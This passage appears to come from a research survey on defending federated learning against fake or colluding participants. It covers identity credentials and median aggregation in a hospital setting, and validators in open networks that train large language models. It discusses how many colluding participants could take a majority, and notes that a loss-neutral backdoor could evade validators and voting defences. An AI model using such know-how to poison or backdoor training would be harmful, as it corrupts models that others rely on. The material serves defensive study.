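An identity check stopped all the fake participants. A trusted authority gave each hospital a digital credential, and the server ignored updates from anyone without one. The model scored 0.873 even when 60% of the participants were fake, almost the same as without an attack. The check didn't help against real hospitals, and the score fell to 0.41 when the two largest reversed their labels. Adding median aggregation restored it to 0.89, because two hospitals out of ten are a minority. Where participants have verifiable identities, an identity check and an ordinary robust aggregator may therefore be enough. Hospitals also had little to gain from taking the risk of federated training here, since a model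 trained at one hospital scored 0.852 on average, compared with 0.869 for federated training without an attack.

### Networks that anyone may join

Some newer systems let anyone take part. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes how contributors trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model without registering or getting approval. The system paid them according to how useful their updates were, which gives people a financial reason to create many identities.

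In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same mechanism to train a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, but on average only 24.4 were active at a time, so thirteen colluding participants would usually have been a majority. Each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end Nvidia B200 GPUs, which would make such an attack expensive but still far more feasible than taking over 250 million phones. The system used an average of 16.9 contributions per round. Contributions could be left out without being malicious, because the system never accepted more than 20 and also rejected updates for low quality. Lidin and colleagues report no attack by a majority.

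*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes an open run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Anyone could join, but a central gatekeeper first checked the software on each machine. A person could still enrol several machines, so the protection depends on whether the check can detect modified software.

These networks have less need for a list of models than phones or hospitals do, because they train on public text. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the loss on a small sample of text fell. It also compared the improvement on that participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, to catch people who copied someone else's work. The validator had the trusted data that a LiD-FL server lacks. LiD-FL would be more useful for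 an app that lets anyone enrol and trains on private messages, where there may be no identity checks or trusted data. A backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged could get past both the validator and LiD-FL's voters.
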